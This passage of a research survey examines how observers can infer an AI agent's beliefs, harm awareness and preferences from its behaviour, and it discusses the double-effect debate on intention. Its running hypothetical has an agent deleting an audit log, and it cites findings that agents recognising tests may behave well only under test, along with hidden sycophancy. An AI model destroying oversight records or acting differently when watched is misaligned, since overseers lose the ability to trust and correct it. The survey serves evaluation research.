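An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

The first theorem in the paper states exactly when this is possible for a change that fixes some variable at a known value. The observer can rule out a decision if its best possible result, given the data, is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. In the simplest case, where the decision doesn't affect the variable and the agent knows nothing else about the case, let $p$ be the share of past cases in which the variable already had its new value. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the average utilities of two decisions in those cases. The observer can rule out the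 second decision if and only if

$$p\,u > p\,u' + (1-p)$$

In the medical example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. With the same success rates, more than two thirds of existing patients would need to have a blood pressure of 1 before the observer could rule out treatment 0. If the share is half or less, no difference in success rates is large enough to rule it out. This severely limits anyone testing an AI system, because the conditions that cause concern are often rare in the tests.

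Data from other environments can help if the agent is grounded in them too. Suppose the hospital plans to give every patient the second drug and a fixed diet, but few existing patients have both the right blood pressure and the right diet. The observer also has records of a trial in which everyone took the drug and ate what they liked. In that trial, 80% happened to follow the diet. If treatment 1 worked for all of that 80% and treatment 0 for half, then under the plan treatment 1 is worth at least 0.8. Treatment 0 is worth at most $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, where the 0.2 assumes it would work for everyone who didn't follow the diet, so the observer can rule it out. With several environments, the observer can use whichever gives the best bound for each decision, so extra data never make the prediction worse.

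The observer also has to know what the agent has learned about the change. If the hospital tells the AI only that something about patients' blood pressure is different, the AI might suppose that everyone now has the opposite value from before. No past outcome would then apply to any patient, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does, or the reverse. Bellot and colleagues prove that after an unspecified change, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data.

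Partial information gives intermediate results. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to older patients and tells it that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, without explaining why. For those patients, the lower bounds are about −0.56 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure. The formula for this case is cautious, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show that it is.

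### Learning more by announcing changes

An observer can learn much more by telling the agent about a change and seeing how it responds. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on this. If the observer knows the agent's utility, and the agent chooses well after being told about many different changes, its choices reveal its model of the world.

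In the medical example, the hospital could tell the AI that a random share of patients will take the second drug, without saying which ones. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 whatever the share, while an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0 once the share passed one third. At one third, treatment 1's advantage of 0.2 for the two thirds of patients not taking the second drug balances its disadvantage of 0.4 for the third taking it. The observer can therefore calculate the −0.4 from the share at which the AI switches. This works only if the AI believes the announcement and responds as it would to a real change.

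### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that are only roughly grounded. Suppose the medical AI's probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.1. The lower bounds then fall from −0.4 to −0.6 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.9 for treatment 0. (The paper reports −0.55 and −0.88, which come from random sampling and so slightly miss the extremes.)

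An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably picks the better decision only when the difference is more than $\lambda$, the observer needs a difference of more than $\lambda$ to rule anything out. In the diet example, the smallest possible difference was $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so an agent that overlooks differences of up to 0.25 might still choose treatment 0.

A more serious problem is that the agent may be pursuing a proxy for the measured utility. The medical AI might have its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the hospital's in at least 90% of the cases where the hospital records a good outcome. The lower bounds then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds drop to −1 and prediction is impossible. The observer needs an independent reason to think the proxy is close to the measured utility,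 because many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

Knowing an agent's causal assumptions can help an observer predict its choices. Suppose the observer knows that the AI thinks no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and the outcome. The AI must then expect patients on the second drug to respond like patients whose blood pressure is 1 without it. Treatment 1 works for all of the latter and treatment 0 for half, so the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1.

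### What the agent believes about unfairness and harm

The same approach can show something about whether an agent thinks it is treating people unfairly or harming them. (Whether such beliefs affect the permissibility of an act is a separate dispute.)

Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition of fairness by Matt Kusner and colleagues, under which a decision is fair to a person if that person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Suppose an AI screens loan applications, and 70% of the women it assesses end up better off. The perceived unfairness is the percentage of all the women assessed who the AI believes would have ended up better off if they had been men, minus that 70%. The AI could believe that this percentage is anything from 0 to 100%, so the perceived unfairness can be anywhere from −70 to 30 percentage points.

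The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that an agent believes it is being unfair, or close to fair, because no record shows how the same person would have fared in the other group. A different definition, direct discrimination, compares the average outcome if everyone belonged to one group with the average if everyone belonged to the other, holding their other characteristics fixed. Behaviour narrows the range for this difference somewhat, but never enough to exclude zero.

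Harm is more tractable. A decision harms someone, on the definition in the paper, if they would have been better off under a default decision. With outcomes of 0 or 1, the expected harm is the probability that the default would have turned out well and the agent's decision turns out badly. Let $E_0$ be the expected utility of the default and $E$ that of the decision. Then

$$\max(0,\, E_0 - E) \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min(E_0,\, 1 - E)$$

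Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would do well under the default and 60 would do well under the agent's decision. At least 10 patients must be worse off under the decision, and at most 40 can be, since only 40 do badly under it. A grounded agent must therefore believe that the harm is between 0.1 and 0.4.

These bounds follow from a result in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), which Bellot and colleagues cite. But both the June 2025 preprint and the conference version of Bellot and colleagues' paper give the bounds as $\max(0, E + E_0 - 1)$ and $\min(E, E_0)$. This must be a mistake, because those are the bounds on the probability that both decisions turn out well. If both decisions always turn out well, the printed bounds put the harm at 1, although nobody is worse off.

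Tian and Pearl also showed that the harm is exactly $E_0 - E$ if the decision never helps anyone who would have done badly under the default. Deleting the log meets this condition, because deleting a record can't save it. Let the outcome be 1 if the audit record survives. The record always survives if the agent deletes the temporary files. Suppose it survives in 1% of cases if the agent deletes the log folder, because a copy exists elsewhere. The harm is then 0.99, and a grounded agent must know this.

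The observer can draw this conclusion without knowing what the agent wants, because the proof assumes only that the agent is grounded. The conclusion therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the log gone from one that doesn't care. It also isn't evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the deletion was a mistake. An agent that wrongly thinks log folders hold duplicates is not grounded, so the observer excluded that explanation by assuming grounding.

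### Whether the assumptions fit current AI agents

All these results assume that the agent has something like a model of the world, and the evidence for this is fairly good for broadly capable agents. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Bellot and colleagues mention that adapting well to many kinds of change, or having rational preferences between interventions, is also sufficient.

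But an agent can be very capable at some tasks and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain decisive steps. It proves that when an agent falls short on the goals being considered, an observer can construct an inaccurate model of the environment under which the agent's behaviour looks competent. An observer might then attribute to the disk agent beliefs that explain every deletion but are wrong about what happens to the files.

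Grounding is plausible for an agent that has trained for a long time in the environment where the observer watches it, but much less plausible for a language-model agent working on a computer it has never seen. The theorems also require records of what follows from every decision in every situation, so the agent must have tried each decision in each situation at least occasionally. If the disk agent has never deleted a log folder, neither it nor the observer can have learned from experience what happens when it does.

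Even access to the agent's model would not solve this. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) considers an observer who knows the agent's world model and its planning method. After any number of episodes, the observer may still be unable to tell how much of the agent's poor performance comes from errors in the model, because the model may be exactly right about everything the agent has encountered and wrong only about actions the agent never tried.

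The assumption that the agent maximises a known utility is also doubtful. AI companies train agents to refuse some actions whatever the expected benefit, and an agent following a rule never to delete audit logs would keep them even if deletion were the better choice under its model. The causal models in the paper also don't allow feedback between variables, whereas a disk agent may run a command, read the result, and change its plan many times in one task. Researchers could treat each step as a separate variable, but the observer would then need data on far more combinations.

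Finally, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if an agent can recognise tests, a finite set of them may fail to distinguish a well-behaved agent from one that behaves well only during tests. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the signs of a test are part of the information on which the agent bases its decision. If the disk agent can tell a simulated disk from a real one, a thousand logs kept safe on simulated disks are all evidence about how it behaves on simulated disks.

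## Measuring language models' preferences from their choices

The previous section's results assumed that the observer already knows the agent's utility. If the agent is a language model, an observer can try to measure its utility by offering it thousands of choices, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. For example, the user could ask the model behind the disk agent whether it would rather lose an audit log or a folder of temporary files. Researchers disagree about how well such answers predict what a model will do when it is working on a task rather than answering questions about its preferences.

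### How the measurement works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a procedure that later studies have adopted or adapted:

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a devastating asteroid impact.
2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and allow only the answers "A" and "B".
3. Repeat the question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and record how often the model picks each one.
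4. Find the utilities that best fit these frequencies.
5. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting.

There are 124,750 ways to pair 500 outcomes, so an algorithm selects the most informative pairs, mostly those with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

Step 4 uses a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues chose, the utility of outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and spread $\sigma_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

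$$P(x \succ y) = F\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $F(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose the disk model chooses to lose the temporary files in 19 of 20 answers. If both spreads are 1, that puts the two outcomes about 2.3 units apart. The formula works much like the Boltzmann likelihood, except that each outcome has its own spread, so a model can have a settled view of one outcome and a vague view of another.

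Models often favour an option because of its position in the question. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no clear preference between two outcomes, it usually answered "A" whichever came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B". They interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better.

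Averaging over both orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose $x$ over $y$ 73% of the time if position didn't matter, but is so biased towards "A" that it picks "A" 99% of the time when the outcomes are equally good. On average, it chooses $x$ only 51% of the time. An observer can avoid this by estimating the position bias separately, as some later studies do.

### What *Utility Engineering* found

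Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. More capable models had firmer and more consistent preferences. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in under 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options, or asked the question after a long software task. The last check is relevant to the disk agent, which would have commands and file listings in its context when it chose.

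The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ for each country. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios can exaggerate a weak preference. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $g$, the exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$, which is large whenever the number of people has little effect on the model's choices. With $a = 0.1$, $g = 0.23$ and spreads of 1, the rate is ten to one, although the model would pick the favoured country only 56% of the time when the numbers of people are equal. Reports of exchange rates should therefore include the choice frequencies used to calculate them.

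### A summary of answers or a goal

Utilities that predict a model's held-out answers are at least a good statistical summary of how it answers such questions. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that these utilities form a value system that guides the model's decisions. If so, the utilities should also predict what the model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes, and the model should switch methods when another would serve its preferences better.

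Their paper has some evidence for this. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, saying which painting to save is still answering a question about preferences. The models also seemed to value some situations for what they led to. In 20 short scenarios, larger models rated starting points roughly according to the chance that each would lead to a good ending. The ratings no longer fitted this pattern when the researchers made the chances unrealistic, so that hard work made a promotion less likely. A simple formula could also predict the utilities from the model's internal activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

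The same paper also shows that one model can produce very different sets of preferences depending on a sentence in the prompt. To compare models with politicians, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that it was a particular politician and then measured its utilities in the usual way. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. An orderly set of answers may therefore describe a character that the model is portraying, and its default character as an assistant could be another example. The preferences still matter, since the disk agent also acts in character, but a different instruction might replace them.

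### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first measured seven models' preferences over four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The 28 resulting rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

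Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve. In the religion rankings, every model's three favourite outcomes involved saving 1,000 people and its three least favourite involved saving one. DeepSeek V3.2 had atheists in both groups. The rule "save more people" would predict many of the choices without any information about religion. Accuracy was highest for religion (0.986) and lowest for policies (0.921), which have no numbers to compare.

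The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text that could win funding for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing which outcome each text could fund. In further comparisons, the researchers changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

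| Text expected to differ | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome clearly improved the work in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an appeal for effort did so in 25. The appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome changed their length by less than 2 words. The work also didn't reliably improve as the difference in utility grew. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Texts written for a preferred outcome were no better than ordinary ones, and the appeal for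 effort produced clearly better texts than those, so the models weren't already doing their best.

A small effect remains possible. The judges tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, and the interval for the rest includes win rates of up to 53.6%. But an effect as strong as that of asking for more effort would have shown up.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences don't motivate models as similar desires would motivate a person or an animal, so an objectionable preference is not necessarily a safety concern. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to do what users ask lets its instructions, rather than its preferences, determine how well it works. Similarly, a conscientious translator may care a great deal which charity benefits from her work and still translate equally well for all of them. This would explain why the model responded to appeals for effort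 but not to prizes.

A preference might also affect a model's choices without affecting its effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, found that models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but found mixed or no effects on task performance. The disk agent's decision about which folder to delete is a choice of this kind, so its owner shouldn't be much reassured by evidence that the agent wouldn't write a better essay to get a log deleted.

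### Choosing a task and then doing it

A hypothetical choice between outcomes has no consequences for the model, so Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as measuring mainly stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. They regard these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to do the work it picks.

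In the first experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice the size of the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The correlation between this difference and a model's capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, but a weaker and statistically uncertain 0.58 among the nine that don't.

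The researchers call this tedium aversion, and point out that a wish to save words would apply equally to creative tasks. The behaviour could also reflect a wish to avoid errors, since there are more chances to make a mistake when sorting a longer list, whereas a metaphor has no single correct answer. An observer could distinguish these explanations by using tedious tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a word many times.

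In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from Quora. The researchers made the other 20 by letting models write whatever they liked, then having a language model devise questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of human questions. This is evidence of a preference that persists across situations, because what models wrote freely predicted what they chose later. But models also preferred well-written questions, and the leisure questions were the only category written by a machine, so style may explain some of the result.

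Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. According to the fitted scores, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this avoidance is a hidden form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of work from 44 occupations, and then began the one they chose. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The researchers stopped them after 300 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word, on average) to save money, but the models had not been told about this limit when they chose.

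More capable models made fewer contradictory choices between questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. For the professional tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out models with a strong bias towards the option in one position. They still prefer the results for all the models, because they regard choices that depend on position as incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat position bias as indifference, so studies using the two approaches could score the same model differently for coherence.

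The three experiments measured only revealed preferences, so they can't show how often those preferences agree with stated ones. Wang and colleagues cite other studies that found gaps between the two. In one, by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, different models stated almost identical values, but their behaviour often diverged from those values.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models "free time" without a list of options. When the models could only write, they produced similar essays. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. In a second setting, the models had a computer, web access and up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and some weaker models had trouble with the tools and stopped early. More capable models used more tools and covered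 more topics. A preference measured in writing may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do with a computer, which is what the disk agent's owner needs to know.

### Preferences in token probabilities

An observer can sometimes measure a model's preference without sampling any answers. Before producing each token, a language model computes a score for every token it could produce. If $u_i$ is the score for token $i$, the model produces that token with probability proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ is a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random-utility model with Gumbel noise. The same formula is also the Boltzmann likelihood with $\beta = 1/\tau$.

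An observer can't separate $\beta$ from the strength of a human's preference, but can set an open model's temperature and read its scores directly. But the scores are for the tokens "A" and "B", so they include any bias towards the letters themselves. And the temperature accounts only for randomness in the final sampling step, not for errors the model made in reaching its scores.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with a single token, and tested whether the choices satisfied six axioms:

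- **Completeness:** the model answers with one of the offered labels.
- **Reflexivity:** two labels for the same investment get equal probability.
- **Monotonicity:** the model favours an investment that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences don't form cycles.
- **Continuity:** if one option gradually improves from worse to better than another, the model passes through a point of indifference.
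- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding an option that is clearly worse than both others doesn't change the odds between those two.

The models satisfied monotonicity, transitivity and continuity almost perfectly, and did worst on reflexivity and independence. Their rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of a preference depended on how the options were presented, which could reverse a choice when two options were close. These results suggest that, in the disk example, adding "delete the operating system" to the list of options might change the odds between the log and the temporary files, although it should not.

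The researchers then estimated each model's attitude to risk by assuming that the utility of an investment with average return $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is $m - c\,(s^2 + m^2)$, where a positive $c$ means the model is averse to risk. Given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%, a model should choose the first if $c$ is above about 1.7. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a user's portfolio would depend on which company's model they asked.

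This method assumes that the model has finished evaluating the options by the time it produces one token, so the researchers tested models without a reasoning step. A model that writes a plan before answering may choose differently, and the score for its final "A" may then mostly reflect how clearly the model had already settled on that answer in its plan.

### Checking against a known reward

Researchers rarely know a model's true preferences, so they usually can't check whether they have measured them correctly. Training a model on a reward they have chosen gives them a partial check. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards set levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for avoiding toxic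 language. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover the reward from what the models wrote.

Their method looks for a reward function that scores the trained model's non-toxic text higher than toxic text from the model before training. On held-out sentences, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Training the original models again with the recovered rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward had. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the true reward.

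This test is easier than it sounds because the researchers already knew that the reward was about toxicity and sorted the examples by it. An observer who doesn't know a model's preferences has no such labels. The recovered rewards also classified the sentences slightly more accurately than the true reward did, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, not closeness to the reward used to train the model.

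The method also produced many different reward functions. Of the 60 saved during one run, Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave toxic text a large penalty, and others mainly gave non-toxic text a large bonus. The researchers see this variety as useful because a practitioner can choose the version that suits a task, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know the model's goal. A model that mainly avoids toxicity might say nothing when in doubt, whereas one that mainly seeks polite conversation would keep talking.

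The method assumes little about planning. It scores finished text and assumes that the trained model's output is better, by the trained model's own standards, than the earlier model's. It therefore can't distinguish a model that wrote what it preferred from one that tried to write something else and failed.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Two other approaches describe in more detail how a model gets from what it values to what it does. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a theory of politeness from cognitive science. Suppose a friend has baked a terrible cake and asks what you think. You may want to tell the truth, to be kind, and to come across as someone who is honest or kind. The theory gives each possible remark $u$ a total utility of

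$$U(u) = w_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + w_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + w_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

where the three terms measure how well the remark informs the friend, how good it makes the friend feel, and how well it projects the intended balance of honesty and kindness. The speaker then chooses among remarks by the Boltzmann rule. In an earlier experiment, people trying to be both honest and kind tended to describe a one-star cake in indirect terms such as "not amazing".

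The researchers gave language models the same situations with eight possible remarks, and found the weights that best fitted the models' choices. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information and less on kindness. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, but by more than the same instructions shifted people's. When two open models were trained further, most of the change happened in the first quarter of that training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

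To interpret the weights this way, Murthy and colleagues have to assume that the speaker plans by imagining a listener, who in turn imagines a simpler speaker. If a language model has only learned that people say "not amazing" about bad cakes, the fitted weights describe its remarks but not how it chose them. The fitted theory predicted held-out answers better than the same theory with randomly chosen weights, roughly halving the average squared error. But that comparison doesn't show whether a different theory would better describe how the models choose.

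*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games that last several rounds, where planning may look like a preference. In an invented example, two players can each put 10 coins into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A player who contributes gets 7.5 coins back, losing 2.5, while the other player gains 7.5. A player might contribute because it values the other's coins more than a third as much as its own. A selfish player might also contribute if it expects the other to repay it by contributing 10 coins in the next round that it would otherwise have kept. The selfish player would gain 7.5 coins from that repayment, so contributing now is worthwhile if it values coins in the next round more than a third as much as coins now.

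Either generosity or foresight could explain a contribution in an earlier round, but foresight can't explain one in the final round, when a selfish player has nothing to gain from contributing. Abels and colleagues use such differences between rounds to estimate a model's preferences and decision-making habits together. Their utility function covers the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also estimate how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better action, how strongly it tends to repeat its actions, and how often it acts at random.

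The researchers can estimate the model's preferences because they allow only these few departures from good planning. If they allowed arbitrary kinds of irrationality, behaviour alone could not separate these from preferences. They also have to make an assumption about how the model expects its partner to act. If they wrongly assumed that it expects no repayment, they would attribute to generosity what it did in order to be repaid.

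The method can also distinguish two disk agents that each delete the log half the time. One is indifferent to the log. The other values it but looks only one step ahead in half of its decisions, and so misses the later harm of losing it. If the user makes the loss harmful immediately, the second agent should keep the log almost every time, while the first should still delete it half the time.

Abels and colleagues tested models in three games about shared resources and collective risks, and also gave them 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. The test results did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. But a description fitted to a model's behaviour in one game helped somewhat to predict its behaviour in the others. This supports the view that something stable guides a model's actions across situations, even if direct questions often fail to measure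 it.

That stable element need not be a goal of the model itself. The fitted descriptions include habits such as repeating the last action, which could carry over between games without any shared goal. The researchers also used prompts to give the models 24 different sets of priorities, so the models may have carried an instruction from game to game. Someone testing the disk agent should first use the instructions it will have in deployment, then vary them. If the agent protects logs only when its instructions mention records, the tester has measured the effect of the instructions.

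## Whether permissibility depends on the agent's reasons

Knowing exactly what the disk agent wanted would not settle whether deleting the log was permissible. Philosophers disagree about whether permissibility depends on the agent's reasons. If it does, an observer who sees only the deletion sometimes can't judge whether it was permissible. Otherwise, the observer can ignore the agent's motives but may still have to find out what it knew.

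### The doctrine of double effect

The standard example compares two bomber pilots fighting on the just side of a war. In McMahan's (2009) version, from *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, each pilot bombs a military site, which also destroys the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the site and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die so that the enemy will surrender in fear, and he bombs the site only because that makes an explosion big enough to kill them.

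Many people think that only the tactical bomber acts permissibly. The doctrine of double effect explains why: it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence and gives four traditional conditions:

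- The act is good or neutral in itself.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Under this requirement, the deletion in the disk example was wrong if the agent knew it was destroying the only copy of the log. An agent that just wanted space could have deleted the temporary files instead, so it had no justification for losing the log even as a side effect. A hostile agent also acted wrongly, so an observer can judge the deletion wrong without knowing which kind of agent did it.

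Intention makes a difference if deleting the log is the only way to free space. Suppose there are no temporary files to delete instead, and a full disk would soon stop a hospital's patient-monitoring software. An observer would see the same command whatever the agent's reason for deleting the log. Under the doctrine, the agent may delete it to keep the software running, but acts wrongly if it uses the emergency as an opportunity to get rid of the log.

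It can also be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Deleting the log would free the space even if a copy survived elsewhere, which suggests that the loss of the record is a side effect. But the agent frees the space by deleting the log, so the loss might also count as part of its plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine as formal conditions that a program can check. They count a harm as a means if the benefit no longer follows once everything involving the harmed objects is removed from the description. Without the log folder, no space is freed, so the deletion fails the test even if the agent only wanted to help. They admit that this definition is far from perfect. Their program also needs the agent's intentions as an input, and the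 disk agent's observer doesn't have them.

Whether observers think an action was wrong may also affect what intention they see behind it. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Someone angry about the lost log may therefore see a hostile aim because they have already decided that the deletion was wrong.

### The case against intention

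Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks it is absurd to make permissibility depend on intention. If a pilot asks whether he may drop his bombs, an adviser who accepts double effect seems to have to reply that it depends on the pilot's intention. The pilot would then have to examine his own intentions to find the answer, although the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world. Thomson also imagines Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to hasten his dying wife's death. It is actually the only cure for her illness, and Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her.

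In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, a debate from 2000, Scanlon explains what is wrong with terror bombing without mentioning intention. A principle of war permits deadly force only for a military objective, with adequate precautions and with expected civilian deaths in proportion to the objective. Killing civilians to spread fear is not a military objective, even if it would end the war sooner. But a raid that destroys a weapons factory and also terrifies the public is permissible if it would have been permissible without terrifying anyone. So if the tactical bomber's raid is permissible, the terror bomber's identical raid is too, even though his reasons are appalling.

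Scanlon thinks people are drawn to double effect because they confuse two uses of a moral principle. In its deliberative use, an agent consults the principle to find out which considerations count for or against an action. In its critical use, someone asks whether the agent gave those considerations the right weight. We can criticise the terror bomber for treating the children's deaths as a reason for the raid, but that reasoning doesn't make the raid impermissible.

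An outside judge doesn't need to see the disk agent's reasoning to ask the deliberative question, which is whether anyone in the agent's position should have deleted the log. To answer the critical question, the judge needs evidence of how the agent decided.

Even on Scanlon's view, intentions can matter indirectly. Suppose you tell a friend about your plans to run for office, and she secretly means to run for the same post. She should stop you, because you are confiding in her only because you assume she isn't a rival. Similarly, a company may give the disk agent access to its records on the understanding that the agent will only tidy them. A hostile agent could then wrong the company just by using that access, before it deleted anything.

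### Replies in defence of intention

McMahan replies that nobody needs to inspect their own intentions to decide what is permissible. A pilot who wants to act permissibly usually won't form an intention until he has decided whether the act is permissible. If a terror bomber asks, he should be told that he must not drop the bombs for the reason he has in mind. McMahan treats Alfred's mistake about the medicine as a separate complication, since a loving husband who reasonably mistook the medicine for poison would raise the same puzzle.

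Scanlon also argues that people can choose their actions but not what they see as a reason. McMahan thinks this proves too much. Suppose a man could save a stranger by making a trivial sacrifice, but he has nothing to gain and doesn't see her need as a reason to help. If he can't choose to see that reason, he can't choose to save her, so Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he may let her die. McMahan concludes that people can decide, after enough reflection, which reasons to act on, though he says he may have misunderstood Scanlon's view.

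Frances Kamm objects that the terror bomber's victims have no complaint about his intention, since the tactical bomber would have killed them too. McMahan answers with a case that relies on the distinction between killing and letting die, which Kamm and Thomson both accept. A murderer is about to kill a man, and you are permitted to stand aside because saving him would break several of your bones. Instead, you shoot the victim yourself so that surgeons can use his organs. He is no worse off, yet you seem to have wronged him. If the identity of the killer can matter even when the victim would die anyway, the killer's intention could also matter.

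These replies show that intention could matter, but the case that it does still rests largely on intuitions about examples. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, finds Scanlon's criticism sound only against an absolutist version of the doctrine, a version Scanlon's critics don't defend.

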